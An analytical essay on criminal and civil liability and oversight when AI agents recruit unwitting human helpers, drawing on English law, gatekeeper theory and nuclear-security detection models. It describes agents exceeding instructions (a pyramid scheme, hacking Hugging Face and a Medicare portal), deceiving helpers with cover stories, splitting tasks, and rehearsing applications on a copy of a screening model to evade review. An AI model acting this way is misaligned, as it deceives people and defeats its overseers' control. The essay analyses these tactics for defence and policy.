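Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, as well as an act. If a manager signs false invoices and an unsuspecting clerk pays them, English law treats the manager as the thief and the clerk as an "innocent agent", someone who carries out part of a crime without knowing it.

Krook, a legal researcher at the University of Antwerp, considers how English law applies when the planner is an AI. In his main example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, in which members profit mainly by recruiting other members. The agent hires people on Fiverr, a freelance site, to register a company, arrange its finances and organize meetings. The scheme is running within weeks, and the user is shocked to discover it.

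On Krook's analysis, the user is not liable because he did not intend a crime, and the developer is not liable because it did not foresee one. Helpers who thought they were doing ordinary office work are innocent agents. The innocent-agent rule normally shifts guilt from the helper to the person directing them, but here it would shift guilt to software, which cannot be prosecuted. The scheme may therefore leave no one criminally liable. This is an example of a "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004.

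Krook sets out three scenarios in the introduction. In the first, the agent goes beyond a lawful instruction, as with the pyramid scheme. In the second, the user is anonymous and nobody can establish what he wanted. In the third, a user tells a team of agents to commit a crime, and the agents then hire people. Krook also examines a lone user who deliberately orders a crime and a group of users who share the instructions.

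For each of these five situations, Krook asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the helper would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine are no. This count overstates the gap in liability, because five of the nine are for the AI agent, which can never be liable. A crime goes unpunished only if the user, the developer and the helper all avoid liability too. But in all five situations, the helper's liability depends on what she knew.

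When the user is anonymous, the helper may be the only person the police can identify. Krook expects the police to have a strong incentive to find some way to hold the helper responsible. That might deter a helper who had considered the risk, but few people offered 25 dollars to book a meeting room will have considered it.

The Law Commission describes a similar gap for lies. In its example, a company lets an AI system write to investors, nobody checks the messages, and the system learns that false statements sell better. The relevant English offence requires that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about it, and both may be hard to prove. The museum's director would be in much the same position if her agent lied to volunteers to get their money.

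The Law Commission adds that such gaps are not necessarily a defect, since people also cause plenty of harm that nobody is liable for. That is a fair point about justice, but the friction argument depends on the law deterring people, so a gap weakens it whether or not the outcome is fair.

### The helper who suspects something

Some helpers suspect the truth but choose not to find out. Courts can treat this choice, known as wilful blindness, as knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man agreed to drive a stranger's car from Mexico to Los Angeles for 100 dollars. He noticed a secret compartment in the boot but didn't look inside. It held 110 pounds of marijuana, and a federal appeals court upheld his conviction.

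The US Supreme Court set out two conditions for wilful blindness in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law. A person must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. English courts can likewise infer knowledge if someone suspected the truth and didn't ask because they did not want it confirmed.

In Krook's pyramid scheme, a person who books a meeting room has no reason to suspect anything. A recruiter who explains to members how they will be paid knows how the scheme works, and not knowing that such schemes are illegal is no defence. The case is harder for a man whom the agent hires to collect joining fees in cash and tells not to give receipts. He is probably not guilty if he feels only a vague unease, but if he avoids asking questions because he thinks he is probably helping a fraud, a court could treat him as if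 he knew.

Suppose the helper does ask, and the agent tells him that the company emails its receipts. If he believes this, he has probably protected himself legally, but the fraud continues. The TaskRabbit worker who asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot was in a similar position, except that his task was harmless. The doctrine of wilful blindness gives people a reason to ask questions, but asking may not help if they can only ask the agent.

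Krook gives wilful blindness only one sentence, suggesting that a "don't ask questions" attitude might be enough for guilt. He also seems out of date on English law when he writes that helpers escape liability if the planned crime never happens, unless they encouraged it. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, it can be an offence to assist a crime that one believes will happen, even if it doesn't. Someone who knowingly helps therefore faces more risk than he suggests.

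Krook's other mistake is to rely on a 1985 ruling that someone who joins in one crime can be liable for a further crime if he foresaw it as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016) and treated foresight only as evidence of intent. A user whose agent goes further than he wanted is therefore harder to convict than Krook implies.

### Why the easiest helpers are the least deterred

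Let *π* be the helper's own estimate that the job is criminal, *c* the chance that she is caught and convicted if it is, and *F* what a conviction would cost her. If she cares only about money, she will take the job when the pay exceeds

*π* × *c* × *F*.

If *c* is 5 per cent and a conviction would cost her 10,000 dollars, a job that she knows to be criminal has an expected penalty of 500 dollars. If she thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the job is criminal, the expected penalty falls to 50 cents, which hardly affects whether she accepts a job that pays 25 dollars. These figures are invented. Most people also have moral reasons to refuse criminal work, but those reasons depend on what they know too.

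The law therefore deters witting helpers much more than unwitting ones, and unwitting helpers are also easier to recruit. This gives the agent a financial reason to hide the job's purpose. It would have to pay this helper more than $500 if it told her the truth, but might only have to pay $25 if it told her a believable story. Dividing the task makes the story easier to believe because each part looks more ordinary.

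The law remains an obstacle to plainly criminal help, such as opening an account with a forged passport, because such a job is hard to disguise. People willing to do it would probably want more money and be more likely to cheat the agent.

### Offences that need no intent

Not every offence depends on knowledge. In English law, a helper's state of mind can matter to different degrees:

| What prosecutors must prove about her state of mind | Example | Could it catch a helper who suspects nothing? |
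|---|---|---|
| She knew the essential facts | Assisting a fraud | No |
| She suspected the truth and chose not to learn it | The same offence, with wilful blindness treated as knowledge | No |
| She suspected | Laundering the proceeds of crime | No |
| Nothing | Selling prescription medicine without a valid prescription | Yes |

The money-laundering rule in the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 matters most to a volunteer who lets an agent use her bank account. If the money comes from crime and she suspects it does, she can be guilty even if she didn't deliberately avoid the truth. The maximum sentence is 14 years. But the money has to come from an offence, and if an AI set up the scheme and nobody had the required intent, she could argue that there wasn't one. The lack of a legally responsible planner might then protect her too, despite her suspicion.

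Krook's pyramid scheme is a less convincing example of a complete legal gap than it appears, because English consumer law bans traders from running such schemes and does not require proof of intent. The current rules took effect in April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The company that the helpers registered could be guilty, and perhaps the user too if he counts as a trader. A trader that took all reasonable precautions has a defence, but someone who told software to make lots of money and then ignored it for weeks would struggle to use that defence.

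The medicine example comes from *Pharmaceutical Society v Storkwain* (1986), in which the House of Lords held a pharmacy guilty of supplying drugs on forged prescriptions, even though nobody had shown it to be at fault. So the law can punish people who have been deceived. A rule like this may well make pharmacists more careful, because they handle prescriptions daily, know the rule and can check a doctor's signature. It is unlikely to affect a student who takes one job from a stranger and has never heard of the offence.

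Another way to avoid the problem of intent is to require companies to prevent crimes. Since September 2025, a large organization in the UK can be guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee, or another person acting for it, commits fraud for its benefit. It has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The offence could apply to a company whose AI agent hires a dishonest helper. It does not clearly apply to a company whose AI agent lies without a human helper, because a person must commit the fraud. The museum is far too small for the offence to apply.

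### Can victims sue instead?

A civil claim usually doesn't require a guilty mind, so it could fill part of the gap. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by a group of lawyers called the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, addresses unintentional harm. The taskforce expects contract and negligence to cover most cases, according to *AI and liability* (2026), a summary of the final statement by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The statement is not binding, though courts are likely to consider it.

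Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and foreseeable harm as a result. A careless user is likely to be liable, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon. The developer of a general-purpose model usually would not be liable for uses it could not foresee, although A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that developers who create a "source of danger" could be.

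An employer is often liable for its employees' wrongdoing, even if it was not at fault itself. The taskforce concludes that this kind of liability cannot extend to an AI, because it requires another legal person to be at fault. But an employer also has some duties it cannot delegate, such as providing a safe system of work. If the museum let its agent organize its employees' work, it could be liable for an injury even if it had chosen and used the agent carefully.

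The taskforce also considers harm with several causes, which matters when an agent divides a task among helpers. If ten helpers each contributed to a loss, the victim may be unable to show that any particular helper's contribution was necessary for it. English courts sometimes allow a claim against anyone who materially contributed to the harm, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle to exclude AI cases. The victim still couldn't use this rule against an unwitting helper who behaved reasonably, because it applies only to people who broke a duty of care.

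Even a successful claim may do little to deter helpers. A helper who earns 25 dollars for a task probably cannot pay a large judgment, so victims would rather sue the user or the developer. When the volunteer rents a server with her own money, nobody suffers a loss that a court would compensate. The museum loses some control over its agent, but that alone is unlikely to support a claim against her.

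### Who is the employer?

Even workers who never think about criminal law may wonder who will pay them. In the JURIST commentary, an Iranian lawyer points out that an AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, so the worker's contract must be with the agent's developer, the company that owns the account, or the platform. RentAHuman advertises that agents "hire" and "manage" workers, which doesn't make clear which of the three it is.

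Existing law often holds whoever uses the software responsible for what it does. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid just because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information from its website chatbot and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. That case concerned misleading information, not hiring, but an owner who blamed their agent for a broken promise to a worker could expect a similar ruling.

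This means the museum could be committed to more than 1,000 dollars, even though its payment software blocks spending above that cap. Suppose the agent has 60 dollars left and promises a student 300 dollars for transcriptions, payable next month. She deals with an account in the museum's name and doesn't know about the limit. If a reasonable person in her position would think the museum had made the offer, an English court might well hold the museum to the full 300 dollars.

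If an agent has no owner, or none the student can find, she has nobody to sue. A cautious worker would then want payment in advance or in escrow, which a marketplace or smart contract can provide.

Labour rights depend partly on how closely the hirer controls the work. In *Uber BV v Aslam* (2021), the UK Supreme Court held that Uber drivers were "workers" and so entitled to the minimum wage, largely because of Uber's control over them. *JURIST* argues that an AI agent's exact instructions could strengthen a similar claim by someone the agent hires. The argument seems stronger for someone who works for the same agent every day than for someone who accepts one half-hour errand and can ignore the next. Courts also disagree about drivers. According to *JURIST*, France's highest court reversed its own position in July 2025, and an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion to the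 UK Supreme Court's in January 2026.

Member states must implement the European Union's Platform Work Directive by 2 December 2026. It requires them to presume that a platform employs a worker when the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, unless the platform proves otherwise. It also requires a human to make some decisions, such as whether to close a worker's account. The directive's effect on a site like RentAHuman would depend largely on whether the site organizes the work or just introduces workers to agents.

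These rules could make help more expensive, because somebody has to pay the minimum wage and comply with the other duties. But they protect helpers from the people who hire them, so they don't give helpers a reason to refuse. Legal protection might make people more willing to work for an agent.

### Laws and lawsuits since 2025

A California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. People who are sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they developed, modified or used can no longer argue in their defense that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. The law gives operators a stronger reason to watch their agents, but it doesn't increase the legal risk for someone who helps an agent unwittingly.

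Criminal law has been harder to apply. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts thought any US criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden. The attacks were autonomous, and there was no evidence that the companies had designed the models to hack.

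A bill introduced by US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make such cases easier to bring. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that the bill would apply federal hacking law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

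Courts may answer some of these questions sooner. A non-profit in California has sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition law over the attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that an outside group has approved. The Indian Express' *AI is going rogue. Who should be held responsible?* reports both cases and notes that courts have yet to decide most of the underlying questions.

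The bill and both lawsuits concern agents that broke into computers or might do so. An agent that pays a student to type, or persuades a volunteer to rent a server, has not hacked anything. The bill and lawsuits may therefore discourage companies from letting agents take resources directly, but they barely affect what agents can acquire through people.

### Should helpers be liable for what they could not know?

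Krook proposes holding users and helpers strictly liable, meaning without proof of fault, where a risk is common knowledge. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's safety measures, though he acknowledges this could criminalise honest researchers. For users, he suggests a law modelled on England's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable if it causes harm. He admits an agent with no record of bad behaviour would be hard to classify as dangerous.

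Krook proposes holding developers strictly liable when their agents create risks to society as a whole. He also recommends an approach from Australia, where courts can infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. A company that released an agent after almost no safety testing could then count as reckless, even if no employee intended any harm. He rejects punishing the AI itself, partly because a user could start a new copy.

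Strict liability for helpers is the hardest of these proposals to defend. Mehta and Deshkumar's study of RentAHuman suggests that most workers there could not tell who was hiring them or why. A court that convicted one of them because an ordinary errand turned out to be part of a crime would be punishing her for bad luck that she could have avoided only by refusing all such work.

English courts have resisted this result when a statute is unclear. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1970), the House of Lords quashed the conviction of a teacher who had let out a farmhouse without knowing that her tenants smoked cannabis there. The judges presumed that Parliament does not intend to make criminals of blameless people unless it says so clearly.

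Strict liability could also encourage prosecutors to blame whoever is easiest to convict. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, gives the example of a fatal 2018 crash in Arizona involving a self-driving Uber test car, after which prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and charged the safety driver instead. The comparison is imperfect because the driver's job was to watch the road and intervene, whereas an unwitting helper has no such responsibility. But a helper may be even easier to single out if the agent's owner is unknown.

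Krook describes a milder rule, in which courts gradually come to expect reasonable care from people who deal with AI agents. His example is a worker who agrees, without checking, to an agent's request to accept a huge transfer of money. Such a duty would be fairer than strict liability, because it would apply only when there was something suspicious to notice. It might also slow an agent down, if workers began to ask for a named client or a phone number before accepting odd jobs. But the duty would not affect requests that have no warning signs, such as an email from a museum asking for two dollars.

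## Whether those who notice can stop it in time

If the law does not deter a helper, someone has to stop the agent before it finishes. Suppose a volunteer finds the agent's request for a server odd and emails the museum's director, who is on holiday for three weeks. By the time the director reads the email, another volunteer has rented the server and the agent has finished the ships' logs. The first volunteer noticed, remembered and talked, as the friction argument predicts, but the director found out too late to stop the agent.

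### Delay helps only after detection

Engineers who protect nuclear sites plan for this problem. Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, a set of training slides from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides protection into detection, delay and response. At a reactor, a sensor detects the intruder, walls and locked doors delay him, and guards respond. Under the "principle of timely detection", the response must take less time than the intruder still needs when the first alarm goes off. If a task takes *T* days and somebody notices it on day *n*, a response that takes *R* days succeeds only if

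*R* < *T* − *n*.

Suppose the museum's agent needs 20 days to get a server, from the first email to a working login, and someone notices on day 8. That leaves 12 days to stop it. A response that takes 5 days stops the agent on day 13. One that takes 30 days ends on day 38, when the agent has already had the server for 18 days.

Slow helpers give the director more time only if the delay comes after someone has noticed the acquisition. Without any delay, the acquisition takes 20 days and someone notices it on day 8, which leaves the director 12 days to act. If the volunteer delays for ten days before anyone notices, the acquisition takes 30 days and someone notices it on day 18, which still leaves 12. If the same delay comes after someone notices, the director has 22 days. In *Critical Components of the Physical Protection System (PPS)* (2013), Sandia National Laboratories accordingly tells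 designers to put delay after detection.

The same course warns that "an alarm without assessment is not detection". The volunteer's email was an alarm, but it would have become detection only once the director read it and worked out what the agent was doing. Her holiday delayed that, and this friction helped the agent. The friction argument tends to leave out delays that people impose on each other rather than on the agent.

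### From noticing to stopping

Bennett (1977), in *EASI*, turned this reasoning into a calculation simple enough for a programmable pocket calculator. EASI stands for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. It divides an intruder's route into steps and works out the chance that guards interrupt him before he finishes:

*P* = Σ *f*ᵢ × *c* × *r*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is the chance that a sensor first detects him at step *i*, *c* is the chance that the alarm reaches the guards, and *r*ᵢ is the chance that they then arrive in time.

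In a teaching example from Sandia National Laboratories' *Subgroup 17S Path Analysis* (2011), a saboteur needs 320 seconds to climb a wall, cross the grounds, break into a reactor building and set explosives. Guards who take 146 seconds on average have a 54 per cent chance of interrupting him. If they take 90 seconds, the chance rises to 88 per cent, and two more minutes of delay at the target bring it to 99 per cent. Adding another sensor after that makes no visible difference. The saboteur's longest step, a 124-second run across the grounds, helps the guards little because they have only a 1 per cent chance of detecting him during it.

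The museum can make a similar calculation. Suppose the 20-day acquisition gives people three chances to notice it. On day 2 there is a 5 per cent chance that the volunteer finds the request odd and reports it. On day 8 there is a 50 per cent chance that the hosting company queries the account, and on day 18 a 90 per cent chance that somebody questions the bill. The chance that at least one of them notices is about 95 per cent.

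If a response takes 5 days, the bill comes too late, and the chance of stopping the agent is about 53 per cent. If a response takes 15 days, the hosting company's query also comes too late, and the chance falls to 5 per cent. For an agent that divides its task among many helpers, the chances of a report calculated earlier are therefore higher than the chance of stopping it.

The comparison with sabotage is too strict in one respect, because a late response can still help. A director who learns about the server on day 25 can ask the volunteer to cancel it, whereas guards who arrive after the explosion have failed completely. A late response fails completely only for finished work, which nobody can revoke.

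### What makes a gatekeeper effective

The director is not the only person who can respond. A gatekeeper is a third party whose cooperation a wrongdoer needs and who can block the wrong by withholding it, such as a hosting company that turns a customer away. A gatekeeper's refusal combines detection with response, since the person who spots the problem can also stop it. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalize people who fail to prevent wrongs that others commit. He thought that it would probably work only under four conditions:

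1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoers themselves.
2. Gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

An AI agent meets half of the first condition unusually well, because no court can punish it. The other half is harder to meet in the museum's case, because a museum that overspends on computing has suffered no serious wrong. No legislature is likely to make hosting companies enforce a museum's budget. The conditions fit better where an agent tries to acquire forged papers, or enough computing power to run beyond anyone's control.

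How well a particular firm can limit an AI agent depends on whether it can detect wrongdoing, whether it gains by refusing, and whether the agent can go to a less careful rival. The answers differ for labour marketplaces, cloud providers and company registries.

The law could also require gatekeepers only to report their suspicions to a regulator, not to disrupt anything themselves. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses such a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels, modelled on the rules against money laundering. Reporting would help against a 20-day acquisition only if the regulator acted within the days that remained.

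### Marketplaces and a test of simple screening

A labour marketplace can see every listing posted on it. Mehta and Deshkumar tried the seven keyword rules mentioned earlier on RentAHuman's listings, and the results suggest how much a marketplace could learn from them. Many listings matched more than one rule, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| What the rule looks for | Listings flagged | Abusive, by the study's count |
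|---|---|---|
| Many places at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Contact or payment outside the site | 18 | 18 |
| Requests to open accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Campaigns to gain followers | 5 | 5 |
| Shared passwords or logins | 4 | 4 |
| Secrecy or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
| Help with login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 51 |

The test's count of 51 abusive listings seems inconsistent with the 35 in the study's six classes. Some listings may appear in two classes, which would widen the gap. If only 35 were abusive, at least 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms, or about one in three. Mehta and Deshkumar also did not count obvious tests and spam as false alarms, and they classified two borderline listings as abusive only after the rules had flagged them.

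Mehta and Deshkumar warn that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording a request for new accounts, keeping messages on the site, or splitting one large listing into several small ones. The rule that flagged the most listings detects bulk buying, so it would miss an agent hiring one person for one job. If the museum's agent advertised for somebody to rent a server, it would probably break none of the seven rules.

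RentAHuman could have policed its listings better in February 2026 with simple rules. Listings that asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as their posters wanted, and several problematic listings carried the site's "certified" badge. Mehta and Deshkumar saw no sign of moderation. The site was only two weeks old then and may have improved since.

It is less clear whether a marketplace gains by refusing a listing. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, observes that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they could prevent. But a marketplace that adds 18 per cent to each client's bill does benefit when an abusive job goes ahead. It may lose much more if workers or payment companies stop trusting it, but that loss would come later than the fee.

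Lawmakers have mostly left platforms to weigh this up themselves. In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) write that platforms almost entirely escape liability for the bad actors who use them. They say courts and legislatures feared from the beginning that liability would hold back innovation, and speculated that market incentives would make platforms police themselves. RentAHuman's first two weeks are a small piece of evidence that those incentives are not enough.

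Even a strict marketplace can refuse an agent only on its own site. The agent can then post the same job on another freelance site or write to people directly, so Kraakman's third condition fails for most ordinary work.

### Identity checks for renting computing power

A cloud provider doesn't see the same things a marketplace does. It knows how a customer pays, how many machines she rents and how much data they send, but not whether she is using them for herself. When the museum's volunteer rents a server with her own card, her account looks like thousands of others.

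Large providers usually ask new customers for a payment card and a phone number, and many let a new account rent few or no high-end chips until someone approves more. They do this to avoid losses from thieves who rent machines with stolen cards and never pay. But the volunteer's card is good, so a provider that turned her away would lose 200 dollars a month and gain nothing.

The US and California governments have tried to go further, though neither aimed its proposal at an American volunteer with one server. In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but it had not finalized the rule when the administration changed a year later. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required checks on customers who rented enough computing power to train a very large model. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

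In 2026, people were still debating what the rules should be. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, argues that nobody should be able to use large-scale computing anonymously at a provider like Amazon Web Services. It also proposes that every agent carry a lasting identifier that traces back to a responsible person or shows that the agent has none. Firms could then refuse to deal with agents known for crime, and somebody could freeze those agents' assets. The newsletter calls this system essential but says that we are nowhere near having one, and that an attempt led by the US government would probably fail.

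Identity checks would help more with responding to an agent than with detecting it. The volunteer would pass one honestly without anyone learning that the server was for an agent. But if the director later asked the provider to act, the provider would have the volunteer's name and phone number, and could perhaps settle in a day what would otherwise take weeks. In the 20-day example, the time saved could make the difference in whether the response arrives in time.

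An agent can also spread its work over several providers. *Hyperdimensional* predicts that groups of agents will divide themselves among dozens of cloud companies, which would make them extremely difficult to dismantle. If five providers each take a different number of days to act on a report, the agent keeps running until the slowest one acts.

### Company registries

An agent can sign contracts and hold accounts in a company's name, and a registry decides whether to create the company. For most of its history, the British registry, Companies House, had to accept nearly any correctly completed form. In 2013, a businessman, Kevin Brewer, registered a company that listed the business secretary, Vince Cable, as a director, to show how little the registry checked. He then told Cable what he had done. The government prosecuted Brewer in 2018, after he had made the same point with other politicians'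 names. Identity checks for new directors became compulsory only in November 2025, twelve years after Brewer first warned the government.

Companies House can now confirm that a director is a real person, but it still cannot easily tell whether she runs the company or has lent her name to an AI agent that does. A public registry gains little from either registering or refusing a company, so it has less reason than a marketplace to ignore warning signs, but also little incentive to act on them. Its staff cannot question the directors of all the hundreds of thousands of companies registered each year.

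If one registry becomes strict, an agent's helper can try another. American states compete for company registrations, and several do not ask who owns a new company. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their owners to the federal government. An agent that needs a company in a particular country cannot choose among registries in this way, but a hosting company will usually serve a foreign firm that pays its bills.

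### How long two incidents took to notice

No one has good measurements of how quickly people respond to an agent that works through human helpers. The best recent figures come from incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without human helpers. These figures measure how fast an organization with large resources notices what its own agents have done.

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least 44 days later. It reported the access to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and between 10 and 40 days after learning of it. The government could hardly have responded before somebody told it.

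OpenAI responded faster in July. Its agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on the 16th. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them. That was nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended.

An organization that noticed as quickly as OpenAI did in July would discover the museum agent's 20-day acquisition on day 9, 11 days before it was complete. If the organization took as long as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, the agent would have had its server for more than three weeks before anyone noticed. Two incidents are too few to establish which speed is typical, and the slowest cases are missing because nobody has discovered them yet.

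A human helper could shorten or lengthen these lags. The volunteer may call the director the same afternoon, which a compromised web portal won't do. But she may also not suspect anything, and she leaves fewer traces on the museum's computers than an agent that breaks in by itself.

OpenAI was late to detect the Hugging Face attack but had the means to end it. *Hyperdimensional* points out that the agents' models kept running on OpenAI's own computers, so as a last resort somebody could have unplugged the machines. But if an agent pays for its own computing through a helper's account, people might know about it for weeks before they find a machine to switch off.

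### When software does the checking

A hosting company that wants to respond within hours may let AI review its new accounts. In the Sandia exercise, cutting the guards' response time from 146 seconds to 90 raised the chance of interruption more than anything else did. Software can read an application, compare it with a million others and suspend the account within seconds, even at night and on holidays. If human checkpoints fail mostly because they are slow, automating them should make human channels harder to use.

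The friction argument also depends on human reviewers being more careful than they are. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of prescribing software in 2006 and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 per cent of its safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may dismiss one that matters. Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the American lender GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one every working minute. Each document had formally passed human review, but he said he had not checked them properly.

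Such habits are hard to avoid because helpers are rare among customers. Suppose a hosting company opens 10,000 accounts a day, one of which belongs to a helper acting for an agent. A filter that flags 90 per cent of helpers and 1 per cent of other customers will send about 100 innocent people to the reviewers every day. Checking them at five minutes each takes one employee more than eight hours, and she will see about 111 innocent customers for every helper. After a month, she will probably expect every flag to be a mistake.

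*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) explains why firms may go on to remove people from the process altogether. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make faster and better decisions than people in more and more kinds of work, so a company that keeps strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. They also doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour even if they wanted to, because of its volume, speed and complexity. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, METR reported that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person spending ten seconds on each would have needed over 190 hours.

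Their larger argument is that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they cannot function without people. People sometimes use this influence deliberately, such as by voting or going on strike, but much of it comes simply from their doing the work. A clerk at a hosting company who finds an application suspicious is a small example. Guarding against AI agents was never part of her job description, so nobody would notice the loss of a safeguard if software replaced her.

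The paper makes a forecast about whole societies and does not measure checkpoints. Firms that lose money to fraud also have a reason to keep whatever checks work, whether people or machines do them. The forecast is most worrying for wrongs that cost the checking firm nothing, as in the case of the volunteer's server, because competition gives the firm no reason to look for them.

If the hosting company screens applications with a widely available model, an agent can also get a copy of that model and practise on it in private. It can try 500 versions of the volunteer's application on the copy and have her send only one that passes. The company then sees no failed attempts and has no alarm to assess. This would not work with a human clerk, because the agent has no copy of the clerk to practise on, and the clerk would tell someone about receiving 500 applications.

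A company can reduce this risk by keeping its screening rules secret, changing them often, and having a person examine a small random sample of the accounts that software has approved. If an employee checks 20 of the 10,000 new accounts each day, she has a 0.2 per cent chance of picking the helper's, but she can check each one carefully and the agent cannot predict which she will choose. Without such a sample, the only person who reads the agent's request may be the volunteer who has already agreed to it.
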